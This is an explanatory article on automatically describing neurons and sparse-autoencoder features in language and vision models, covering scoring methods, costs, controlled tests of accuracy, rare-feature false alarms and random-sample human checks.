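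Detection also corrects a bias in simulation. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, points out that a simulator given a broad description could predict activity on the word "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation. For detection, the group mixes active excerpts from each tenth of the feature's activation range with random inactive ones, so a broad description produces false alarms.

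Paulo and colleagues estimated what it would cost to score 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each:

| Test | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

One-pass simulation requires the model's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which the companies that sell the best closed models do not provide. A researcher using one of those models would have to pay for token-by-token simulation. EleutherAI estimated the cost of describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 or $8,500, depending on the models used, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods.

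Scores from the cheaper tests correlated with human ratings about as well as simulation scores did. Human raters judged 81 descriptions against about 700 excerpts, and the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. An even cheaper method uses a small embedding model to compare the description with each excerpt. It costs about $50 per 100,000 features, but its correlation with the ratings was only 0.32, so it is mainly useful for identifying very bad descriptions.

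A description can get a high detection score and still be too imprecise to find the feature in a large body of text. Half of the test excerpts activate the feature, but in ordinary text fewer than one context in 10,000 does. Suppose a scorer using a certain description correctly classifies 90% of the active excerpts and 90% of the inactive ones. In a million contexts of ordinary text, of which 100 are active, it would flag 90 active contexts and about 100,000 inactive ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

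*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports that Bills and colleagues got their best scores by showing the explainer only the top five excerpts, and that adding weaker ones lowered the scores. Paulo and colleagues found the reverse when they tested on the whole activation range. Descriptions written from top excerpts were concise and specific but failed on weaker activations, while those written from a broad sample covered more but were sometimes too vague. The earlier work tested on top excerpts, which explains at least part of their advantage there. On the new tests, descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those by Llama 3.1 70B, and both scored similarly to a person's.

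SAE features scored significantly higher than neurons, and larger dictionaries scored higher than smaller ones. Counting only the most active neurons on each token raised the neurons' scores, but they stayed below those of SAE features. Yes-or-no questions suit a unit that is exactly zero most of the time, so the test may account for part of the gap. The result is compatible with the finding by Arora and colleagues that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, since a unit can be useful for tracing a computation and still be hard to describe.

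Even these surveys did not cover every feature. The team collected activations on 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in each layer were never active, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With text closer to what the SAE had been trained on, only 1% were never active. A safety researcher may be looking for a rare feature, and a survey can miss it because the text did not contain its concept.

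Other features are active often enough but have no simple pattern in their inputs. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but its input description had a detection score of only 0.6 (guessing would give 0.5). Paulo and colleagues described such features by their effects. They forced the feature on while the model wrote text, had an explainer describe the change, and measured how much the altered text raised the probability that a scorer model assigned to that description. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on this test. Some apparent failures of automatic description may therefore have come from describing a unit's inputs rather than its effects.

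### Training the explainer and the simulator

In 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They kept simulation but made it efficient enough to run on every candidate description. They described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, though the two are sometimes related. For example, one neuron is most negative in excerpts about places such as Portland and Puget Sound, and most positive in excerpts that mention the east.

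Their most effective change was to have the explainer write many descriptions of the same neuron and keep the one with the highest score. For a neuron in the last layer, five attempts produced these scores:

| Candidate description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Technical terms or official documentation | 0.01 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
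| Certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |

A single attempt would probably have produced a bad description, and someone reading it might have concluded that the neuron had no clear meaning. The gains from extra attempts shrink quickly and follow a power law closely enough that results from up to 25 attempts predicted those from up to 50.

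Choosing among so many candidates requires a fast simulator. Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict all the activations directly from a description and a text, without the long prompt that GPT-4 had needed. They then trained an explainer on the winning descriptions. With 50 attempts, the trained explainer did as well as the untrained one would with about 150. For the full survey, they used 25 attempts for each neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative ones. Some seemingly helpful changes lowered the scores, including more worked examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning, possibly because they made the candidates less varied.

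The team compared its descriptions with those of a human expert on 100 random neurons. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. With an untrained 70-billion-parameter simulator, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. Each automatic description was the best of 25 attempts, while the expert, who could also see the scores and revise, made about three attempts and spent 3.6 minutes on each neuron. This is a reasonable comparison of what each can produce with little effort, but it does not show that the program would outscore someone who studied a neuron for a week.

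The drop from 0.61 to 0.38 also shows how much a score depends on the simulator, since the descriptions and neurons were the same. The average of 0.61 therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL, which came from a different subject model, texts and simulator. Top excerpts also made up 20 of the 25 in Transluce's validation tests, compared with half for GPT-2 XL. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may learn links between words and activations that a person reading the description would not see. Choosing the best candidate had a smaller effect, since scores on fresh excerpts differed by only 0.04 on average.

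### Agents that run experiments

All of these methods depend on existing text or images. Researchers studying single neurons also make new inputs, and a program can do the same. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a method from Microsoft Research in which a language model writes new text to fit a description, and a program checks whether the unit activates more on that text than on ordinary text.

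MAIA, a system that Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues presented in 2024, repeats this process for units in vision models. It gives GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, tools for finding the images that most activate a unit, generating images from text and editing existing images. GPT-4V proposes a description, designs an experiment and uses the resulting activations to choose the next one. For the curve detector that looked like a clock detector, such an agent could generate images of a square clock and a bare arch and compare the unit's activations on them.

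The team used new images to compare MAIA's descriptions with those written by people with the same tools and those from an earlier one-step method. For each description, a language model wrote seven image prompts that should activate the unit and seven that should not. A separate copy of the model, given one description at a time, then chose from the 42 prompts for all three descriptions the seven most likely and the seven least likely to activate the unit. A good description produces a large gap in activation between the images generated from the two sets. This tests breadth better than ten stored excerpts do, although it depends on the image generator producing images that match the prompts.

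On a dataset in which dog breeds tend to appear against particular backgrounds, MAIA also picked out neurons that tracked a breed regardless of the background. A simple classifier built on those neurons did better on the test images than one built on all the neurons.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several agents to write more than one description for each neuron in a language model. The first agent lists everything that the excerpts that activate the neuron most might have in common. A second splits the list into single conditions, and a third groups conditions with similar meanings. A fourth repeatedly rewrites the description of each group, and each time it is given the scores of all earlier versions.

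| Model and layer | Descriptions per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 5 | 5.05 | 0.453 | 0.508 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 10 | 5.53 | 0.334 | 0.390 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 9 | 2.49 | 0.539 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 9 | 2.37 | 0.469 | 0.567 |

Rewriting raised the score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. In a check on 20 Llama neurons, the gains had nearly stopped after five rounds. The grouping step determines the number of descriptions, so five descriptions per neuron do not prove five unrelated meanings. The method also improves each description on the texts in its own group, so the full set may not predict the neuron's activation on a new text whose group is unknown.

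*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) combines several concepts into a single prediction by describing a neuron in a vision model as a weighted sum, such as 0.8 × "dog" + 0.3 × "fur". To simulate the neuron on a new image, the method estimates how strongly each concept is present using SigLIP, a model that compares images with texts, as CLIP does. Its descriptions got ablation scores more than three times as high as earlier ones. The weights matter because a neuron's weaker responses often involve different things from its strongest ones, as with the Ghana neuron in CLIP.

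A better explainer model can also produce a different description. The website Neuronpedia, which hosts descriptions of many models' units, lists two for the same neuron in GPT-2 Small, both written with OpenAI's 2023 method. GPT-4 Turbo's description is about names of people and places, while GPT-5's mentions a particular basketball player and, separately, strings of repeated numerals and symbols. The site gives no score for either, so it is not clear which predicts the activations better, but only GPT-5's description would lead a researcher to suspect that the neuron is polysemantic.

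### What a full survey can be used for

The most practical use of a full survey is search. A researcher who wants to know which parts of a model respond to deadlines can search the descriptions for that concept, rather than picking a neuron and hoping it is relevant. OpenAI's team turned all the GPT-2 XL descriptions into vectors, grouped similar ones and had GPT-4 name the groups, according to a passage quoted in Willison's blog post *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which shares the paper's title. Transluce built a tool that lets users look up the neurons behind a particular answer, search them by concept and change their activations.

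In trials of the tool, users found false associations inside Llama that underlay known errors. They saw neurons with descriptions about the Bible become active on examples unrelated to it. Nobody would have found these neurons by choosing which ones to study from the question alone. The trials also showed that users needed precise descriptions, because changing a neuron's activation can affect any other text on which it is active. A search can also find only what the descriptions mention. If a neuron responds to deadlines but is described as responding to "dates", a search for deadlines may miss it without the user knowing.

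A survey also shows how the quality of descriptions varies across all units, so readers don't have to judge a method by its best cases. In the GPT-2 XL survey, the most common scores in most layers were near zero. In the Llama survey, they were near or above 0.5, and the scores in layers 14 to 18 and the last two layers formed two peaks. An average would hide these peaks, which suggest that those layers contain one group of neurons that is easy to describe and another that is not.

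With every layer covered, researchers can also ask where in a model description works best, though so far the answers disagree:

- Bills and colleagues found that scores fell with depth in GPT-2 XL.
- Choi and colleagues found that they fell from layer 1 to layer 11 of Llama and then rose again.
- Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features scored lowest in the first few layers and about the same in the rest.

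The studies used different models, units and tests, any of which could explain the disagreement. One survey is not enough to conclude that late layers hold concepts people can't understand.

Surveys can also help researchers choose what to study closely. Someone had to notice curve detectors before researchers could pick them for close study. OpenAI's team instead searched for neurons whose activations depended on context in a way that a simple list of tokens could not explain. The neurons they found included some that respond to similes and some that respond to breaks in a repeated pattern.

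### Costs per unit

The Transluce survey cost about $21,100, or $0.046 per neuron. The explainer accounted for $15,951 and the simulator for $5,174. The explainer generated 25 candidate descriptions per neuron for each of two signs, about 23 million altogether, and the team discarded 24 of every 25. The $21,100 excludes the cost of training the two models and running Llama on billions of tokens to collect activations.

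Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, estimated that writing one description for each of a million features would cost $200, while checking them by detection would cost about $5,900. Most of the money goes into testing when a method writes a single description per unit, but into writing when it produces many and has a cheap simulator to choose among them.

| Work on one unit | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
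| One description, by Llama 3.1 70B | $0.0002 |
| Detection score, by Llama 3.1 70B | $0.006 |
| One-pass simulation score, by Llama 3.1 70B | $0.036 |
| Best of 25 descriptions for each sign, with scores (Transluce) | $0.046 |
| Token-by-token simulation score, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2.19 |
| Check of one description by paid raters | $2.20 |

The last figure comes from *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), which planned for three raters and 180 inputs per neuron in a vision model. Even with that many ratings, the expected error in the measured correlation was 20% to 25%.

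Agents add computation by revising descriptions repeatedly. For a Llama neuron with five descriptions, five rounds of rewriting mean about 25 revisions, each with its own score. That is similar to the number of candidates Transluce used for each sign, but each rewrite can't start until the previous one has been scored, and the agent has to read a growing list of earlier attempts. An agent like MAIA also has to generate images, which takes further computation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation may rule out describing every neuron in a very large model.

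At Transluce's rate, describing all 1.6 million neurons in Qwen3-32B would cost about $75,000. Describing the roughly 36 million expert neurons estimated for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B would cost about $1.7 million at the same rate. A large company could afford either. Having raters check one description per neuron in Qwen3-32B would cost $3.6 million, while checking a random sample of 500 would cost $1,100.

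## Controlled tests of whether the descriptions are right

A high explanation score means that a simulator predicted a neuron's activations well on about ten excerpts. It doesn't show that the neuron is active wherever the described thing appears, or that the model uses the neuron for that thing. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested both claims on OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, so the descriptions they tested should have been among the best in the survey.

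### OpenAI's most confident descriptions

The researchers built two sets of sentences for each neuron. They used the first to test whether the neuron was active on all the words or phrases that fit the description. GPT-3.5 listed 20 of these and put each in a sentence. For the second set, the researchers searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each fit the description. In a manual check, more than 95% of the sentences were valid.

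On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the words that fit their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the words that activated the neurons (recall). The F1 score, a kind of average that is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real descriptions were informative. Still, a neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

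Any activation above zero counted, however weak. This can lower the recall figure, because a description may fit a neuron's strong activations but miss the weak ones. It can also raise the precision figure, because even a weak response to "Thursday" would have counted as a success.

Among the 300 neurons, those with higher explanation scores did not have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 had explanation scores between 0.8 and 1, so this is weak evidence about lower scores, but a researcher could not have found the reliable descriptions by raising the cut-off. To explain why, Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation score reflects the mistake only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 10,000 does, the chance is 0.05%.

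Some descriptions are too vague to be right or wrong. More than 30% of those in OpenAI's survey contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. Another reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it's unclear whether a question mark counts. Huang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to write descriptions in a programming language than in English.

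To test whether the model uses the neurons, they swapped activations between two runs. For example, GPT-2 XL might correctly complete both "The year after 2023 is" and "The year after 2000 is". If a neuron carries the year, copying its activation from the run on 2000 into the run on 2023 should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They used only tasks that the model solved perfectly, so the model's own mistakes could not explain a failed swap.

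A single neuron rarely represents a whole concept, so they swapped groups of neurons. They chose neurons with descriptions about numbers, verbs, times or places, which make up about 27% of the survey. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and recalling a capital city. For each task, they ranked the neurons in three ways: by the score of a description that mentioned the concept, by how closely the neuron's activations tracked the concept in the test sentences, and at random.

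Neurons chosen by description changed the answers about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons described as responding to numbers did better than random ones, but much worse than neurons chosen by their activations. The descriptions would have been almost useless for editing how the model handles verbs or capitals.

The neurons themselves do not fully explain this result. Swapping every neuron in the MLP layers under test had a strong effect on every task, and in the first layer the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. Those neurons were ranked by their activations on the test's own sentences, which gave the ranking an advantage over the descriptions. OpenAI's descriptions also covered only the neurons' inputs, and a neuron can respond to a concept without passing it on. Still, hundreds of neurons carried each concept, and the descriptions failed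 to identify them. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A description can be accurate without revealing anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using versions of Pythia with random weights. Pythia is a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the random versions had weights of the same average size as the trained model's, and some of these also kept the trained model's vector for each token. Others were the models before their first training step.

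The team trained SAEs on the trained and the random networks, took 100 features from each SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B describe the features and score the descriptions by fuzzing. In a control, every token got a fresh random vector each time it appeared, so there was nothing consistent to describe, and the scores were near chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest model the two sets of scores overlapped across layers.

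Random weights preserve some of the structure in their input. Suppose a token's vector is a sum of two features, f₁v₁ + f₂v₂. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives f₁(Wv₁) + f₂(Wv₂). This changes the directions but keeps the strengths f₁ and f₂, which an SAE can recover. The network's non-linear steps complicate this, and in toy experiments they sometimes made the data look sparser. Heap and colleagues did not settle how much of the result comes from structure in the text and how much comes from the random network.

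The features in the random networks mostly responded to single words. One was active on "trainers", whether the excerpt was about people, simulators or shoes. A random network turns the same word into a similar vector each time, so a feature like this exists before any training. An explainer can describe the feature correctly and earn a high score, but that score is not evidence that the network has learned a concept.

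Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different words and still fit their descriptions. The average score does not show this difference because it counts a feature for one word as much as a feature for an idea. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

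*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, includes a similar comparison on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. SAEs from the trained network did clearly better on most tests that used labelled data, but only slightly better on automatic description scores. This supports the narrower reading that the SAEs differ but the description scores largely fail to reflect the difference. However, the random network scored higher on one labelled test. Simple classifiers applied directly to the activations were right 94% of the time on the trained network and 84% on the random one, so even a good result on labelled data can depend heavily on the input text.

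Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained transformer and randomised parts of the SAE instead, fixing either its feature directions or its activation patterns at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of causal editing. The scores therefore do not show that an SAE has found the directions the model uses, although the features could still reflect real knowledge because the transformer was trained. Clear patterns in random directions similarly misled researchers interpreting BERT.

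### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct description of most real neurons, so some researchers build artificial cases with known answers. For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) wrote more than 2,000 small functions and asked language models to work out what each one does by trying inputs. Some functions transform numbers or strings of letters, others imitate a neuron that responds to one concept or to either of two, and the rest look up facts, such as a country's capital. Some have planted exceptions, such as a function that returns the capital of every country except those in South America.

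In one case the hidden concept was road transport. GPT-4 tried "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and got a high value only for "car". It then tried "bicycle" and "airplane", then "bus" and "boat", and concluded the function responded to ground vehicles. This is close to how a careful person would work, but overall the GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

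| Function | How the researchers judged the answer | Agent alone | Ten examples, no experiments | Agent with ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Running the agent's code | 33% | | |
| Strings | Running the agent's code | 23% | | |
| Strings | Matching description to examples | 82% | | |
| Concepts | Matching description to examples | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Facts | Matching description to examples | 78% | 74% | 92% |

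A second model judged each description by choosing which of three examples matched it, so random guessing would succeed a third of the time. The two rows for strings show how lenient this test is, since a description can be good enough to identify the right example but far too imprecise to reproduce the function.

The agent did much better on concepts when it started with ten examples, two of which fit. Without them, it tended to try common words such as "apple" and "dog", which would never reveal a function that responds to spiders. It also tended to miss the planted exceptions. GPT-4 is an old model now, so the failure rates are out of date, but any agent that can try only a limited number of inputs can still miss the ones that matter. Success on these functions also doesn't guarantee success on neurons, because each function has a short correct description and a neuron may not.

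For vision models, *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests a neuron's description by having an image generator draw what it mentions. The researchers then compare the neuron's activations on these pictures with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. One measure is the AUC, the share of pairs of one generated picture and one photograph in which the generated picture has the higher activation. If three generated pictures give 2, 5 and 9, and three photographs give 1, 3 and 4, the generated picture has the higher activation in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Guessing would give 0.5. The other measure is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation for the photographs.

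They checked the method on neurons in the output layer, where each neuron stands for a known category. Correct labels had an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels had an AUC between 0.44 and 0.49. They then compared three ways of describing neurons in the second-to-last layer of models trained on ImageNet photographs. MILAN writes captions, CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to match neurons to words, and INVERT chooses from the dataset's labels.

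| Model | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

MILAN's descriptions did little better than random labels. Some were phrases such as "white areas" or "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw, so the test itself may explain part of the poor result. INVERT chooses its labels to maximise the AUC, which gives it an advantage here. All the methods did worse in a network's early layers. *LINE* (2026), which presents a newer method for describing neurons in vision models, still uses both of CoSy's measures.

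### Which scores notice a wrong description

CoSy can miss that a description is too narrow, because it generates test images from the description and does not check what else activates the neuron. If a neuron responds to all dogs but its description is "poodles", every generated poodle will activate it strongly and the AUC will be near 1.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* how the choice of score creates such blind spots. They imagine a neuron that responds to pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. IoU, one score they compare, is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

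| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, the descriptions "pet" and "animal" have the same recall, because both cover everything that activates it. Measuring precision would expose "animal" as too broad, but it wouldn't show that "dog" and "cat" are too narrow. People who check whether a description fits a neuron's top images are measuring only recall, so they will tend to accept descriptions that are too broad.

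The researchers turned this into two checks and applied them to 18 scores from earlier studies and standard statistics. They started with a correct description and a label for each input showing whether the description fits. In one check, they deleted half of the positive labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the other, they added false positive labels until the number of positive labels doubled, to imitate a description that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both checks. Only five did so reliably: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds.

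Correlation passed when the inputs were a random sample but failed when half of them were top examples, as in OpenAI's survey. With that mix of inputs and real neurons, doubling the labels lowered the score in only 60% of cases. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is why descriptions with very high explanation scores did poorly in Huang and colleagues' test. CoSy's measures had the opposite weakness, as deleting half of the labels lowered its AUC in 53% of cases and its difference in averages in 60%.

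They also ranked the scores by how well they separated correct descriptions from incorrect ones, using neurons whose role was already known. Correlation on a random sample did best, at 0.88 out of 1, while correlation with top examples scored 0.66. Passing the checks is only a minimum requirement, because a description of a random network's feature for "trainers" could pass all of them.

Oikarinen and colleagues traced most of the failures to units that are rarely active. When a neuron was active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall changed when the extra labels were added. The failing scores changed less as activity became rarer. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to active and inactive inputs, was one of these failing scores. A detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts measures the same thing.

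### Rare features and false alarms

As with detection scores for SAE features, a description can do well on a balanced test and still produce mostly false alarms when the feature is rare. A short formula gives the size of the effect. Let p be the share of tokens on which a feature is active. Let h be the share of those tokens that the description correctly picks out, and f the share of silent tokens that it picks out by mistake. Of all the tokens it picks out, the share on which the feature is really active is

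ph / [ph + (1 − p)f]

Take a description that is right 90% of the time on active tokens and 90% of the time on silent ones, so that h is 0.9 and f is 0.1. It scores 0.9 on any balanced test. The share of its picks that are correct depends on how rare the feature is:

| The feature is active on | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| 1 token in 2 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |
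| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% |

In the last case the F1 score is 0.0018, although on the balanced test it would have been 0.9. For at least half of the picks to be correct, the description could be wrong on at most 0.009% of silent tokens. A test with 50 silent examples is far too small to show that. A description that is wrong on 1% of silent tokens would still make no mistakes on 50 of them about 60% of the time. Ruling out an error rate above 0.009% with 95% confidence would take around 33,000 silent tokens without a mistake.

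The 10% error rate is too high for ordinary text, where most tokens that don't activate the neuron don't come close to fitting the description. Deliberately adding near misses makes the test harder, but the scores then need correcting for how often near misses occur in real text.

How much the error matters depends on how the description is used. A researcher with access to the model can read the feature's activation directly and doesn't need the description to predict it. The danger is in treating an inactive feature as evidence that the concept in its label is absent. If a feature labelled "deception" is active on only one in a thousand of the passages that fit its label, its inactivity is almost no evidence that a passage contains no deception.

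### Putting labelled features to work

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether labelled SAE features are useful for detecting concepts and for steering a model towards them. As concepts, they used the automatic descriptions of features in Google's Gemma 2 models published on Neuronpedia, with 500 in each test. A language model wrote passages that contained each concept, and near misses that used a related word in another sense.

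| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference in means is a simple method that averages the model's activation vectors over passages with the concept, subtracts the average over passages without it, and uses the result as a direction. With only 144 labelled passages per concept, it easily beat the SAE features at detection. When Wu and colleagues added passages without the concept until only about 1% contained it, the methods' ranking hardly changed.

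Much of the SAEs' weakness at detection came from the descriptions. When the researchers ignored the descriptions and used the labelled passages to choose the best feature in the same SAE for each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE usually contained a feature that could detect the concept, but the descriptions pointed to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues say the published descriptions lean towards single words and miss more abstract ideas. However, a method that only counts words reached 0.914, so the better features may have tracked only typical vocabulary.

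For steering, the researchers added a feature's vector to the model's activations while it answered an ordinary request. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the request and how fluent it was. The researchers combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, so one poor rating sharply lowered the overall score. Asking the model to include the concept worked best by far. The features that were better at detection steered no better than the original features. A feature can be a good sign that a concept is present without being a good way to produce it, which fits what Huang and colleagues found for neurons.

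*Position* (2025) accepts that SAEs perform worse than simple methods on concepts that people can name in advance, and argues for using SAEs to discover concepts nobody has thought of. Difference in means can't do that, because it needs labelled passages. But the description matters more in discovery, because there is no labelled data to correct it with.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply in *Steering LLMs?* that SAE features can steer well if they are chosen and labelled differently, which they call a partial rebuttal. Instead of a language model's descriptions, they used the topic tags that users give posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They looked for features that were active mainly in posts with one tag, and kept the best 50 feature-tag pairs from each forum.

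These features steered Gemma 2 9B almost as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that had scored about 0.6 in AxBench. They did much better than difference in means had done there, but not as well as prompting. The method also worked on a layer that the researchers had held out during development. When matching tags to features, they penalised false alarms as if each tag appeared in only one post in 1,000. They report that this worked much better than treating tagged and untagged posts as equally common.

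The result does not overturn AxBench, because Wu and colleagues measured the average performance of a sample of features with published descriptions, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen picked the best 50 from dictionaries of about 131,000 features. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with Neuronpedia's descriptions, their results were about as poor as AxBench's. Some of the improvement came from the choice of features rather than better labels, since the chosen features steered better than random ones even under their old Neuronpedia descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen's tags are also simpler than AxBench's concepts, and prompting improved with them too.

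They also attribute the difference to AxBench's use of a single steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept. The reply's more useful finding is that the features steered nearly as well without the step that checked each feature's effect on the output. For these features at least, a label based on inputs alone was good enough to predict the effect.

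### Which errors grow with scale

Some of these problems get worse as models and surveys grow. In the SAEs that Heap and colleagues trained, 32 features are active on each token. The dictionary for the smallest Pythia model has 32,768 features, so the average feature is active on one token in 1,024. The dictionary for the largest has 262,144, so the average feature is active on one token in 8,192. If a description is right on 90% of active tokens and 90% of silent ones, the share of the tokens it picks out that are actually active falls from 0.9% to 0.1%, although its score on a balanced test stays the same. In the same study, the gap between trained and random networks was smallest in the largest models.

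Searching a bigger survey also turns up more wrong matches. Suppose a model has 10 features for deception, and one in every 10,000 other features has a description that mentions deception by mistake. A search of 100,000 features would return the 10 real ones and about 10 false ones. If there were still only 10 real ones among 10 million features, a search would return about 1,000 false ones. A larger dictionary may contain more real ones, but a reader can't tell how many from the search results alone.

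Other faults already existed, but researchers could see them only once they had many descriptions to compare. Researchers needed hundreds of features from trained and random networks to show that the scores overlap, since a single feature for "trainers" in a random network would have been a curiosity. A vague phrase looks harmless in one description but is recognizable as a defect of the explainer when it appears in 30% of them. Huang and colleagues could compare described neurons with random ones only because OpenAI had described every neuron in the model, and Wu and colleagues could find the better features only by searching the whole dictionary.

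## Checking a random sample of neurons by hand

Close study examines a few neurons that someone chose, while an automatic survey covers every neuron but gives each one little attention. Researchers can also draw a few hundred neurons at random, few enough for people to judge each one. Because the sample is random, the result holds for the whole model within a calculable margin of error. That margin accounts for chance differences between samples but not for mistakes in judgment. The main dispute about this kind of study, over an essay from October 2026, is about how to judge the neurons.

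### People judging units of vision models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* whether the units of larger models are easier to understand. This seemed plausible because a larger model has more units to spread its features over, which reduces the need for superposition, and because models trained on more data make decisions more like people's. The researchers compared nine models, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and drew 84 units at random from each.

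The judges were online workers. In each trial, they saw nine images that activated a unit most and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two further images activated it more. They never had to put the unit's meaning into words. For each model, 63 workers did 40 trials each, which gave every unit 30 answers.

When the reference images were photographs, workers chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models. Guessing would give 50%, so workers would score 80% if they knew the answer in 60% of trials and guessed in the rest. Synthetic images from feature visualization helped less. Neither larger models nor larger training sets raised the scores. The ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did worse than InceptionV1, the oldest model in the comparison, although most differences between models were not statistically significant.

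That 80% came from the easiest test, which paired one of the most activating photographs in ImageNet with one of the least activating. The researchers repeated the experiment on two models using less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic reference images it fell nearly to chance. The units that were clearest in the easy test were not reliably the clearest in the harder ones. The activations formed one smooth distribution with no separate peak at the top, so the less extreme photographs probably did not produce a different kind of response. The workers had learned what the extremes looked like, which told them little about the rest of the range.

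A high score also doesn't show that a unit has only one meaning. If a unit responds to cats and cars, the reference photographs will include both, and a worker can choose a cat over a landscape without seeing any connection between cats and cars.

The researchers picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, because convolutional networks tend to have more units in later layers. Their average therefore gives each layer equal weight, however many units it has. If a model had one layer of 900 units, 60% of them clear, and another of 100 units, 90% of them clear, sampling by layer would give 75%, even though only 63% of the model's units were clear. Depth made little difference in most of the nine models, but in the two trained with CLIP's method, units in later layers were much easier to judge than units in early ones.

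Even this simple task would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000, or $3.57 per unit, for all of the roughly 7,000 units that Zimmermann and colleagues count in InceptionV1. At that rate, judging every unit in GPT-2 XL would cost $1.1 million. The researchers looked for a shortcut, such as predicting how easy a unit is to judge from how rarely it is active, but found none.

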